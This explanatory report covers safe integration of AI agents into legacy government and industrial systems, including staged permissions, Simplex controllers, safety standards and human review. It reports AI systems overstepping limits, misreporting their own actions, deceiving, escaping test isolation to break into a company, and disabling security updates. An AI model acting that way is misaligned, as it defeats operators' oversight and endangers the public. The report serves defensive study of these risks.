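On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help and planned to release it in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had done.

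The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it difficult to balance staying in scope against pushing through obstacles. On an old system, the two are hard to separate. An agent that tries another route after a command fails will repair more jobs, but it may also use a shared password from a script to get around a block that the agency put in place on purpose.

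These reports give no failure rates and mention no tests on legacy software, so nobody can use them to predict how often an agent would overstep on a benefits system. But this newer version was worse than the previous one at staying within limits, so the agency has reason to repeat its own tests whenever a supplier changes the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes its better performance on professional work but gives no result for staying within scope. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, a barrier that doesn't rely on a model following instructions.

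In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. Several American banks then reviewed their own AI agents, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. No bank had suffered a similar incident, but some now separate agents from critical systems, limit how long they can work, and keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. One source said the July incident had shown that written instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions.

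The banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it started. The benefits agency would need both functions, because if an operator disconnected the agent at 1:20 a.m., the payment job it had submitted at 1:14 would keep running. Stopping that job would leave a second half-finished run, so the operator should probably let it finish and hold the file.

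### When faults outpace staff

Keeping agents out of live systems also carries risks. De Pommerol and colleagues argue that people can no longer interpret all the alerts, logs and tickets in time, and that old systems depend on a few experienced operators. Their firm has an interest in selling the remedy, and they present no results from a named client. The patching rush gives some independent support to their claim about volume. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 internal staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. HeadTopics, citing the security firm Qualys, reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

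Slow, careful testing also carries some risk, because attackers can use a published flaw while staff are still checking the patch. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. He told Forlini he hopes the surge in patches will peak and then subside.

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. An agent that installed patches faster would not solve this problem, but an agent could help by listing the old programs that depend on a component, testing the patch on a copy and reporting what broke. None of this requires permission to change the live system. An agent could also help staff decide what to fix first. A researcher quoted by HeadTopics said that of 100,000 vulnerabilities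 published in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The rest may still be exploitable, so prioritizing fixes reduces the risk of delay but does not remove it.

An agent could also have phoned somebody about Knight Capital's unheeded warning emails, without any authority over the trading system.

The case for letting an agent act is strongest when nobody can respond in time. If the payment run stops at 1:10 a.m. and isn't restarted until morning, 250,000 people may receive their money a day late. Suppose that restarting it incorrectly would pay them all twice, and that the agency considers one double payment as bad as 50 delays. If q is the chance that the agent restarts the run correctly, letting it act is worthwhile when q > 50 × (1 − q), so q must exceed 50/51, or about 98%.

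By the rule of three, the agency would need about 150 correct restarts in a row to be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 2% wrong. If the payment run stops ten times a year, collecting that many from the live system would take 15 years. The agency therefore has to create faults like those that really occur in a copy of the system. It should also consider whether phoning an operator would be enough. If an operator can wake up and give the right command within an hour, the agent saves an hour rather than a day, so it must be much more reliable.

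### Permissions in five stages

The agency can extend an agent's permissions gradually and require evidence before each extension. The numbers below suit the invented system.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence the agency needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read logs, schedules and job status | Every test write from its account fails, and its queries lock nothing |
| Propose | Recommend a command and phone an operator | Experts find no dangerous advice on 100 past incidents, including several where the right action was to wait |
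| Act in a copy | Run commands on a copy that cannot reach the bank or the live system | The copy reproduces a recorded night, including the follow-on jobs |
| Act reversibly | Take listed actions on the live system, such as adding disk space | It has handled 150 varied faults in the copy without harm, and staff have timed the reversal of each action |
| Act with approval | Take one irreversible action at a time, such as resuming the payment run | Duplicate checks and payment counts work, and software runs only the exact command that a person approved |

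The agent needs its own account from the first stage, so that the log records its work separately from everyone else's. The agency should test the agent's advice on incidents it has not shown the agent before, and experts should count dangerous proposals separately from useless ones. An agent that often recommends calling an expert may be inefficient, but it is less worrying than one that recommends a full restart even once.

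Testers should also use the copy of the system to check whether the agent stays within its permissions. They could create a fault that the agent can repair only with a password left in a script. The agent should stop and ask. Testers should judge the result from the system's logs, since GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own actions. This stage may be the hardest to reach, because an agency that doesn't know all its follow-on jobs can't be sure that the copy contains them.

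**Reversible actions** don't need approval each time, but many are reversible only for a while. The agent can safely hold a job for ten minutes, but holding it past the bank's deadline delays thousands of payments. The permission should therefore include a time limit that ordinary software enforces. Some actions on physical equipment can't be undone at all.

For **irreversible actions**, the approver needs to see the consequences as well as the command. A useful request would show that resuming the run writes 250,000 payments worth about $309 million, while starting again writes 500,000, half of which are already in the file. The agency should keep such requests rare, because people who approve many of them stop reading closely. The engineer on duty must also not control the approval step. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default, but a senior employee told the Financial Times that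 engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention.

The agent should return to only proposing actions whenever the supplier changes the model, programmers change a job on its list or one of the two experts leaves. If it ever uses an account or command outside its permissions, it should go back to read-only access until staff know how that was possible. The agency also needs to be able to switch it off on a busy night. Shutting down an agent can interrupt the work it has taken over, so some banks are testing backup processes. The operators could prepare by running the nightly jobs without the agent once a month and stopping at least one job on purpose each time.

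## Adding AI to old industrial control systems

The benefits agency can contain many of an agent's mistakes by holding the payment file for a few hours. Operational technology rarely allows such a delay, because a command takes effect as soon as the pump or breaker moves.

Suppose a water company pumps drinking water into a tank on a hill, and the water flows down from there to a town. A controller from 1988 starts the pumps when the water in the tank falls to 2 metres and stops them at 4 metres. The company wants to add AI that predicts the town's demand, so the pumps can run when electricity is cheapest.

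### How industrial control differs from office computing

Mistakes at the pumping station have physical consequences. If the pumps run too long, the tank overflows onto the road below. If they stop too long, the town loses water, and dirt can enter pipes that have lost pressure.

Some equipment also has to respond within a fixed time. A relay that protects a power line may have only about a tenth of a second to open a breaker after a short circuit. The pumping station can respond more slowly, since its water level changes over minutes.

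Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, and its designers didn't expect outsiders on the network. Modbus, a communication protocol from 1979 that many controllers still use, can't check who sent a command. In 1988 this hardly mattered, because a controller's only cable led to the control room.

Engineers also get few chances to stop the equipment and test it. If a full tank supplies the town for eight hours, they can stop the pumps for at most that long, and they can't cause an overflow to see what happens.

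### Advice and control

In an advisory role, a model forecasts tomorrow's demand or detects a failing pump, and an engineer decides what to do. In closed-loop control, software sends the model's output to the equipment, measures the effect and adjusts the next command without anyone approving each step. The same forecast can be used either way, and it becomes part of the control system once software uses it to set pumping times directly.

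The main official advice on adding AI to industrial control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other American agencies and agencies from six other countries. It sorts uses of AI by their distance from the equipment. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. In control rooms, predictive models warn operators about faults and estimate when machines will need maintenance. Language models mostly run on the business network, using data exported from the plant. The list includes both established and potential uses and gives no results from named plants, so it shows where AI might fit but not how well it works there.

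Advice can do harm too, especially when real faults are rare. Suppose a model checks each of the company's 40 pumps once a day, or 14,600 checks a year. Ten pumps develop a fault that year, and the model detects nine of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, which adds about 146 alarms. Only nine of the 155 alarms, or about 6%, are real, so engineers may soon stop taking them seriously. For this reason, CISA and its partners tell owners to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults.

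A company may also acquire AI without planning to. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that makers of industrial control systems now build AI into their products. A replacement controller could therefore include an AI model, and the company should ask whether the model only advises or also adjusts the equipment.

### How AI can fail on old equipment

Old sensors drift. Suppose dirt gradually makes the level sensor read 40 centimetres too low. The 1988 controller stops the pumps at a reading of 4 metres, when the water is really at 4.4 metres. The tank overflows at 5 metres, so the unused space at the top absorbs the error and nobody notices. An AI system might use this seemingly wasted space to store more water while electricity is cheap. If it filled the tank to a reading of 4.7 metres, the real level would be 5.1 metres and the tank would overflow.

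Training data may lack the conditions that matter most. If three years of records contain no large fire, a model may learn that the town uses little water at night and let the tank fall to 1 metre before cheap electricity starts at 11 p.m. A warehouse fire at 10:45 would leave firefighters with half the reserve the old controller kept. A model can also become less accurate as conditions change, for instance after a builder adds 500 homes.

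An interlock is a device or rule that blocks a dangerous combination of actions, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. In old plants, an interlock may be just a relay that somebody wired in and never added to the drawings. Some limits were never built in because the old controller's normal operation stayed within them. The company's pumps start two or three times a day, since the tank takes hours to fall from 4 metres to 2. Suppose the motors overheat if they start more than four times an hour. Nobody needed to write down that limit in 1988, but an AI system that responds to electricity prices every five minutes could start the pumps far more often.

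A model can also give the right answer too late, even if it is fast on average. Suppose a controller on a power line needs an answer within 100 milliseconds, ten times a second. The model usually takes 40 milliseconds but exceeds the limit once in 100,000 runs. At 864,000 runs a day, about nine answers would arrive late. Engineers therefore need to know the model's longest response time, and they have to decide in advance what the controller does when an answer doesn't arrive in time. Running the model in the cloud can add delay.

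Finally, AI may need a network connection that the plant never had. In August 2026, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers exposed to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The attackers' tools could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The agencies believed the attackers were mostly studying the plants to prepare for later disruption.

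Obscurity used to give old plants some protection, because attackers needed rare expertise to achieve anything. Security experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that AI is sharply lowering that barrier. An attacker with a language model could then understand a company's controller better than the company's own staff do.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and no one outside has a permanent connection into it. A one-way link works well for forecasts that an engineer reads. Closed-loop control from outside also requires sending commands back into the plant, so the company would have to accept an inbound connection or run the model on a computer inside the plant.

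Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that plants following the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should have little risk from built-in AI. Under those standards, engineers divide the network into zones and allow only the connections they have listed. This would block a model from contacting its vendor without permission, but it wouldn't stop a model that is allowed to run the pumps from sending them a bad command.

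### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners grouped their advice, which is voluntary, under four principles. BP, Cisco and several companies that sell industrial security products contributed to it.

The first principle is to **understand AI**, including how it can fail and how staff can come to depend on it. The agencies want operators trained to check a model's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or what they can see and hear. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

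The second is to **consider whether the plant needs AI at all**. Owners should first check whether an established technology would do. At the pumping station, a timer that runs the pumps mostly when electricity is cheap, while keeping the level between 2 and 4 metres, might achieve most of the saving. In the agencies' fictional example, an AI system for a generator is meant to predict failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. Buyers should not treat these targets as typical results. Owners should also ask vendors whether a product works without the internet and how to switch its AI off. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved.

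The third is to **establish governance and assurance**, which means deciding who is responsible for what and testing the system in stages. Engineers start on test equipment, move to a realistic copy that may include real controllers, and only then try the system on the live plant. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI controls. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards industrial plants require.

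The fourth is to **build in oversight and failsafes**. Owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log the AI's actions under a separate identity, and record a known good state they can return to. They also need emergency plans that cover AI failures and a way to bypass the AI. The agencies urge particular caution when AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

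This advice leaves the hardest work to the owner. The agencies set no acceptable failure rate, and a known good state is hard to record in a plant whose drawings are wrong. A person can take part in the decision when a tank fills over an hour but not when a breaker must open in a tenth of a second, so conventional automation has to make decisions that fast.

Returning to manual operation may not work for long either. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. An industry coalition that is asking for more security funding cited the figure, and respondents may have overestimated or underestimated what their organisations can do. A company can measure its own ability more reliably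 by running its pumps by hand for two days.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, adds to these principles. It recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. In one of its examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts. The guidance covers office computing, but its limits would presumably apply at least as strongly to industrial equipment such as pumps.

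In April 2026, CISA and other American departments published a guide to "zero trust" for operational technology that takes account of the limits of old equipment (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*). Zero trust means assuming that an attacker may already be inside the network and checking every user, device and message. The National Security Agency followed with its own document in October. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still refers readers to the December 2025 guidance, which therefore seems to be current.

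### A simple controller that can overrule the AI

Engineers can also design the plant so that it stays safe even when the AI is wrong. Lui Sha described one such design, Simplex, in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex has a complex subsystem that performs better, a simple subsystem that is highly reliable, and logic that checks for danger and switches between them (*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois slides based on Sha's). The whole system keeps the safety of the simple subsystem and gains the features of the complex one (Crenshaw, 2008).

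At the pumping station, the AI would be the complex subsystem. The simple one would do little more than stop the pumps when the tank was nearly full. It can't wait until the water reaches 5 metres, because the pumps need four minutes to stop without sending a damaging pressure wave through the pipes. If the logic checks the level once a minute, the water could keep rising for five minutes after the last safe reading. With the pumps at full power and nobody using water, it rises 3 centimetres a minute, or 15 in all. Suppose the sensor can also be wrong by 10 centimetres. The simple controller must then take over at

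5.00 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 4.75 metres.

As long as the level stays below that boundary, the AI can make any pumping decision without causing an overflow. The engineers don't need to understand the model, and they can replace it without verifying the simple controller again.

The simple controller needs its own sensor. If its safety check shared a sensor with the AI, the 40-centimetre drift from the earlier example would make both read 4.7 metres while water poured over the rim. A separate float switch at 4.75 metres would still stop the pumps.

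A second AI model would be a poor substitute for the simple controller, because both models might have learned from the same three years without a fire. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's view that building a system in several different ways can make it more or less reliable, depending on the design. The most important thing is a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working. In one comparable aviation design, a flight guidance system too complex for the highest safety certification sends steering commands to an autopilot that has that certification.

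The design fails if nobody knows where the safe boundary is. Suppose that in 1997 engineers found a crack in the tank wall, 4.3 metres up, and patched it. The controller never filled the tank above 4 metres, so a light patch was enough, and the repair report has since disappeared. The new safety check lets the AI fill the tank to 4.7 metres every night. After a few months the wall gives way, even though the sensor, the AI and the simple controller all work as designed.

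A plant can also have boundaries that no one thought to check. The float switch guards against an overflow, but preventing the motors from overheating because they start too often would require a separate check that counts their starts. Finding an old plant's boundaries means inspecting the equipment and asking operators what they avoid doing, which may take longer than installing the AI.

The company could start by limiting the AI to conditions the plant has already handled. If the plant's records show levels between 2 and 4 metres and no more than three pump starts a day, the simple controller can enforce those limits. The AI would save less money, because it could only choose when to pump within the old range. The company could then widen one limit at a time after checking that it's safe to do so, for example inspecting the wall before allowing 4.2 metres. Even the old range isn't completely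 safe, since equipment weakens with age and the AI may combine familiar conditions in new ways.

The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. Stopping the pumps prevents an overflow, but a float switch stuck in the "full" position would cut off the supply during a fire. The engineers could add a second switch so that an alarm sounds when the two readings differ. But each addition makes the controller more complex, and they have to stop before it becomes another system that nobody understands.

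### Why testing alone can't establish safety

Suppose the company would rather have no simple controller and rely on the AI itself to prevent overflows. It wants to show by testing that the AI fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. The University of Illinois slides give the usual formula, which assumes a constant average failure rate. If λ is the number of failures per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is

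R(t) = e^(−λt).

The test must be long enough that a system that fails once every 10 million hours on average would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. By the rule of three, that takes about 3 times 10 million hours, or 30 million hours, which is about 3,400 years of continuous testing. If the system failed once during the test, the same confidence would require about 47 million hours in total.

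A company with 1,000 identical stations could collect 30 million hours in less than three and a half years. But the stations would have to run the same software in similar conditions, and changing the model would restart the count. A simulator can run faster than real time, but it tests only the conditions its developers included, and they may not know about the patch or the motors either.

The old controller couldn't pass this test either. If it had run since 1988 without a dangerous failure, those 38 years would support only a dangerous failure rate below about one every 111,000 hours, or 13 years. That record would also be evidence only about how the company has used the controller so far.

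The Simplex design greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the AI pushes the water to the boundary no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the simple controller fails to stop the pumps no more than once in 10,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows at most once in 10 million hours. Testing the first claim takes about 3,000 hours, or four months, without the AI reaching the boundary. Testing the second takes about 30,000 successful stops, which a test rig could complete in three weeks at one a minute. The calculation fails if something the two systems share, such as a sensor or power supply, can affect both, and a test rig can't show how a float switch will behave after ten years in a damp tank.

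### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The third of its four safety integrity levels allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of continuous operation. The standard requires evidence from the whole life of the system, rather than the 3,400 years of testing it would take to demonstrate that rate. IEC (2025), the draft of its second part, covers management, documentation, design, verification, validation and operation.

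For the tank, engineers would first identify the hazard, an overflow, and decide how unlikely it must be. They would then write a precise requirement, such as stopping the pumps within four minutes of the water reaching 4.75 metres. They can calculate the hardware's failure rate from known rates for its switches and relays. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, so the standard instead controls how people specify, write, review and change it.

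Neural networks fit badly into this process. A reviewer can trace the requirement about 4.75 metres to a particular line in the simple controller's program. A trained network's behaviour results from thousands or millions of numbers, no single one of which represents the requirement. The reviewer would have to rely much more on testing, which can't demonstrate such low failure rates.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the 2010 edition, and IEC says the new edition's scope clarifies the position of AI. The draft of the first part, published by the British standards body BSI, divides software into technology classes. Engineers could use the standard on its own for class I, but for class II they would also have to meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. IEC planned to close voting on the second part on 13 November 2026.

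The additional requirements have also been slow to arrive. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered the part of TS 22440 that will contain them. A later part with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026. Until both parts are complete, engineers have ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and available methods.

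According to BSI, TS 22440 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes, and AI that helps engineers design or check safety functions. The water company can build a conventional safety function without waiting for TS 22440. Its float switch and simple controller contain no AI, so its engineers can assess them under the 2010 edition, though laws such as the EU AI Act may impose separate duties.

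## Keeping human oversight effective

Most safeguards for using AI on an old system rely on a person, such as an expert who checks a drafted rule, an engineer who reads the new Java code, or an operator who approves a restart. These checks may add little protection if that person doesn't know the system either.

Suppose a model translates part of the invented benefits system and leaves out the widows' exception because the description it worked from also omitted it. One of the two experts might notice, because she remembers claims of that kind. A programmer hired last month would see tidy Java that matches its description and approve it. The agency's records would show a completed human review either way.

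The new programmer would probably also ask an AI tool what the code does. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or to guide their review. An AI explanation can direct a reviewer to the right lines, but if it comes from the model that wrote the code, it may repeat that model's original misunderstanding. Contributors who know the code less well don't necessarily get more careful reviews. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, reviewers approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members.

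### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, and to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

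Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. But operators take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act immediately doesn't have that time.

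Even highly motivated people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour while monitoring a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator also has no good way to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

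The loss of operators' manual skill may take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and their successors have not. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues from other people's studies, and some of it applies poorly to software. The limits on attention it describes matter more for someone supervising an agent or a pump at night than for a code reviewer, who can take a week and read a passage of code ten times. Its point that automation leaves people with the tasks it can't do applies to both. Suppose two experts maintain a benefits system and a model takes over all the routine changes. The experts will get only the cases that the model couldn't resolve,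 and trainees will never do the easy jobs that the experts learned from.

### Experiments on reliance and skill

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells in a tissue sample exceeded a 25% threshold, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The AI was right in some of the 560, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

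People with relevant knowledge are less likely to follow wrong advice. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), much of the strong evidence for automation bias came from paid online participants doing tasks they had no stake in. Studies of experts doing work like their own found a much weaker effect or none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. The benefits agency's two experts may therefore be good reviewers, while their most likely replacements are more at risk of accepting errors.

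The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. If approving a translated program takes one click and rejecting it requires a written report, the agency is encouraging its reviewers to approve it.

There is less evidence that people lose skills they already had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season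 could explain some of the drop.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of learning a new skill by having developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), 52 junior engineers took part, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test without finishing significantly faster. The result is somewhat more credible because Anthropic published it despite selling a coding assistant. But the test measured short-term learning of one library, so it doesn't show how AI affects learning over years of maintaining COBOL.

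Good work with an AI tool can also hide how little someone could do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But those who asked also did worse alone than their results with AI suggested, and a manager who judged staff by AI-assisted work would likewise overestimate what they could do without it.

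### How much code people can review

At 200 lines an hour, reviewing the benefits system's six million lines of code would take 30,000 hours. The two experts, each working 1,600 hours a year, would need more than nine years if they did nothing else.

The rate comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), which analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. It found that individual reviews were effective at 200 lines an hour or less, but even then caught only "more than half" of the defects in code. The data came from a training method in which developers review their own programs, so these reviewers knew the code well.

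AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, by a seller of review software, gives a higher rate. It recommends staying below 500 lines an hour and never reviewing more than 400 lines at once. Even at 500 lines an hour, the six million lines would take 7.5 person-years. Neither source measured how fast people review decades-old COBOL that is new to them. That is probably slower, because a paragraph of code can depend on definitions thousands of lines away.

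Adding a second reviewer doubles the review hours but less than doubles the number of defects found. If each reviewer independently finds half of the defects, together they find 75%. If neither knows about the widows' exception, the second is unlikely to help find defects in that rule.

AI increases the amount of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged. Ten months later, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. AI adoption wasn't randomised. In the researchers' more cautious model, it accounted for an increase of about 46% at April 2026 usage levels.

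The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the growth in volume covers the same period, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

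He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the study didn't count defects or incidents, and it could not rule out harm to quality. This is a serious gap for the benefits agency, because nobody would undo a change that overpays people by one cent until someone noticed the error. The company was also an unusually favourable case, and the increase in output was small and not statistically significant in its repositories from before 2022.

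Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and developers working on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, though this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", the group with the most signs of automation, the review rate was below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review.

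Review by another AI model helps least where a rule isn't written in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on functions with planted bugs that broke professional conventions, such as an insurance calculation that always divided by 365 days. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five runs on one interest rate function, the AI reviewer criticized the sorting of the data, missed the wrong formula and judged the code correct. Each test had only five functions, but a benefits system contains many rules of this kind.

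### The British air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a failure at NATS, which runs most British air traffic control, disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. AI was not involved. The Civil Aviation Authority appointed an independent panel, whose findings it published as *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

The cause was a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software that prepared plans for controllers had to find the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It selected a waypoint with the code DVL, which it identified as Deauville in France. In the original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it, and the software shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on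 the same plan, and both had shut down within about 20 seconds.

| Local time | Time since failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering plans by hand |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | NATS first contacts a specialist on call at home |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | The specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | Flight restrictions begin |
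| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | NATS contacts a design expert |
| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | NATS speaks to the software's supplier |
| 12:58 | 4:26 | The supplier tells engineers how to isolate the faulty message |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting the software didn't help because the plan was still first in another system's queue. Each time the two systems reconnected, the queue sent the same plan and the software shut down again. The NATS engineers knew the individual systems well, but the supplier better understood how the systems interacted. The supplier estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call. The design expert hadn't recognised the fault message, and NATS had no clear document showing how its systems were connected.

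If NATS had called the supplier one hour after the failure and recovery had then taken just as long, automatic processing would have resumed at about 11:20, more than an hour before the stored data ran out. The earlier call might have saved less time than this, because the engineers' work before the actual call helped the supplier rule out some causes.

Working by hand kept flights safe but was too slow to keep them on schedule. Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour, while the software typically handled 800 in a busy period. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff.

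The processing software wasn't decades old, but it had still lost a check. Tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version would have detected that the result was invalid and sent the plan to a person while it kept processing the others. The supplier left that check out when it substantially rewrote the software in 2021. NATS hadn't known the check existed, so it had no reason to ask whether the new version still had it.

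### Making the benefits agency's reviews count

The agency can't give every line the same attention, so its experts should review code according to how much harm an error could do. If 5% of the six million lines decide who receives money and how much, reviewing those 300,000 lines at 200 an hour takes 1,500 hours, or less than six months for two people working on nothing else. They can also review a random sample of the remaining code to check whether they have underestimated its importance. This recommendation rests mostly on arithmetic. He et al. likewise recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, but they didn't test the effect.

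The agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors the same way it measures its tests, by planting known errors in copies of the code. Suppose it plants 20, including wrong rounding and a missing condition, and the reviewers find 12. Their observed detection rate is 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the reviewers also found 30 real errors, the code probably had about 50, of which about 20 remain. This estimate assumes the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

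The reviewers should know that some errors are deliberate, and the agency must remove all the planted errors afterwards. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. A separate test on copies should avoid most of that problem. Planting errors gives the agency a measurement, but it won't necessarily make reviewers better at their work.

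Asking reviewers to **predict the output first** has more experimental support. For a claim with a monthly payment of $1,237.20, a reviewer would write down the increase she expects, $15.46, before seeing the new program's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But the method has limits, since the experts in the pathology experiment made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. None of this research tested COBOL reviewers.

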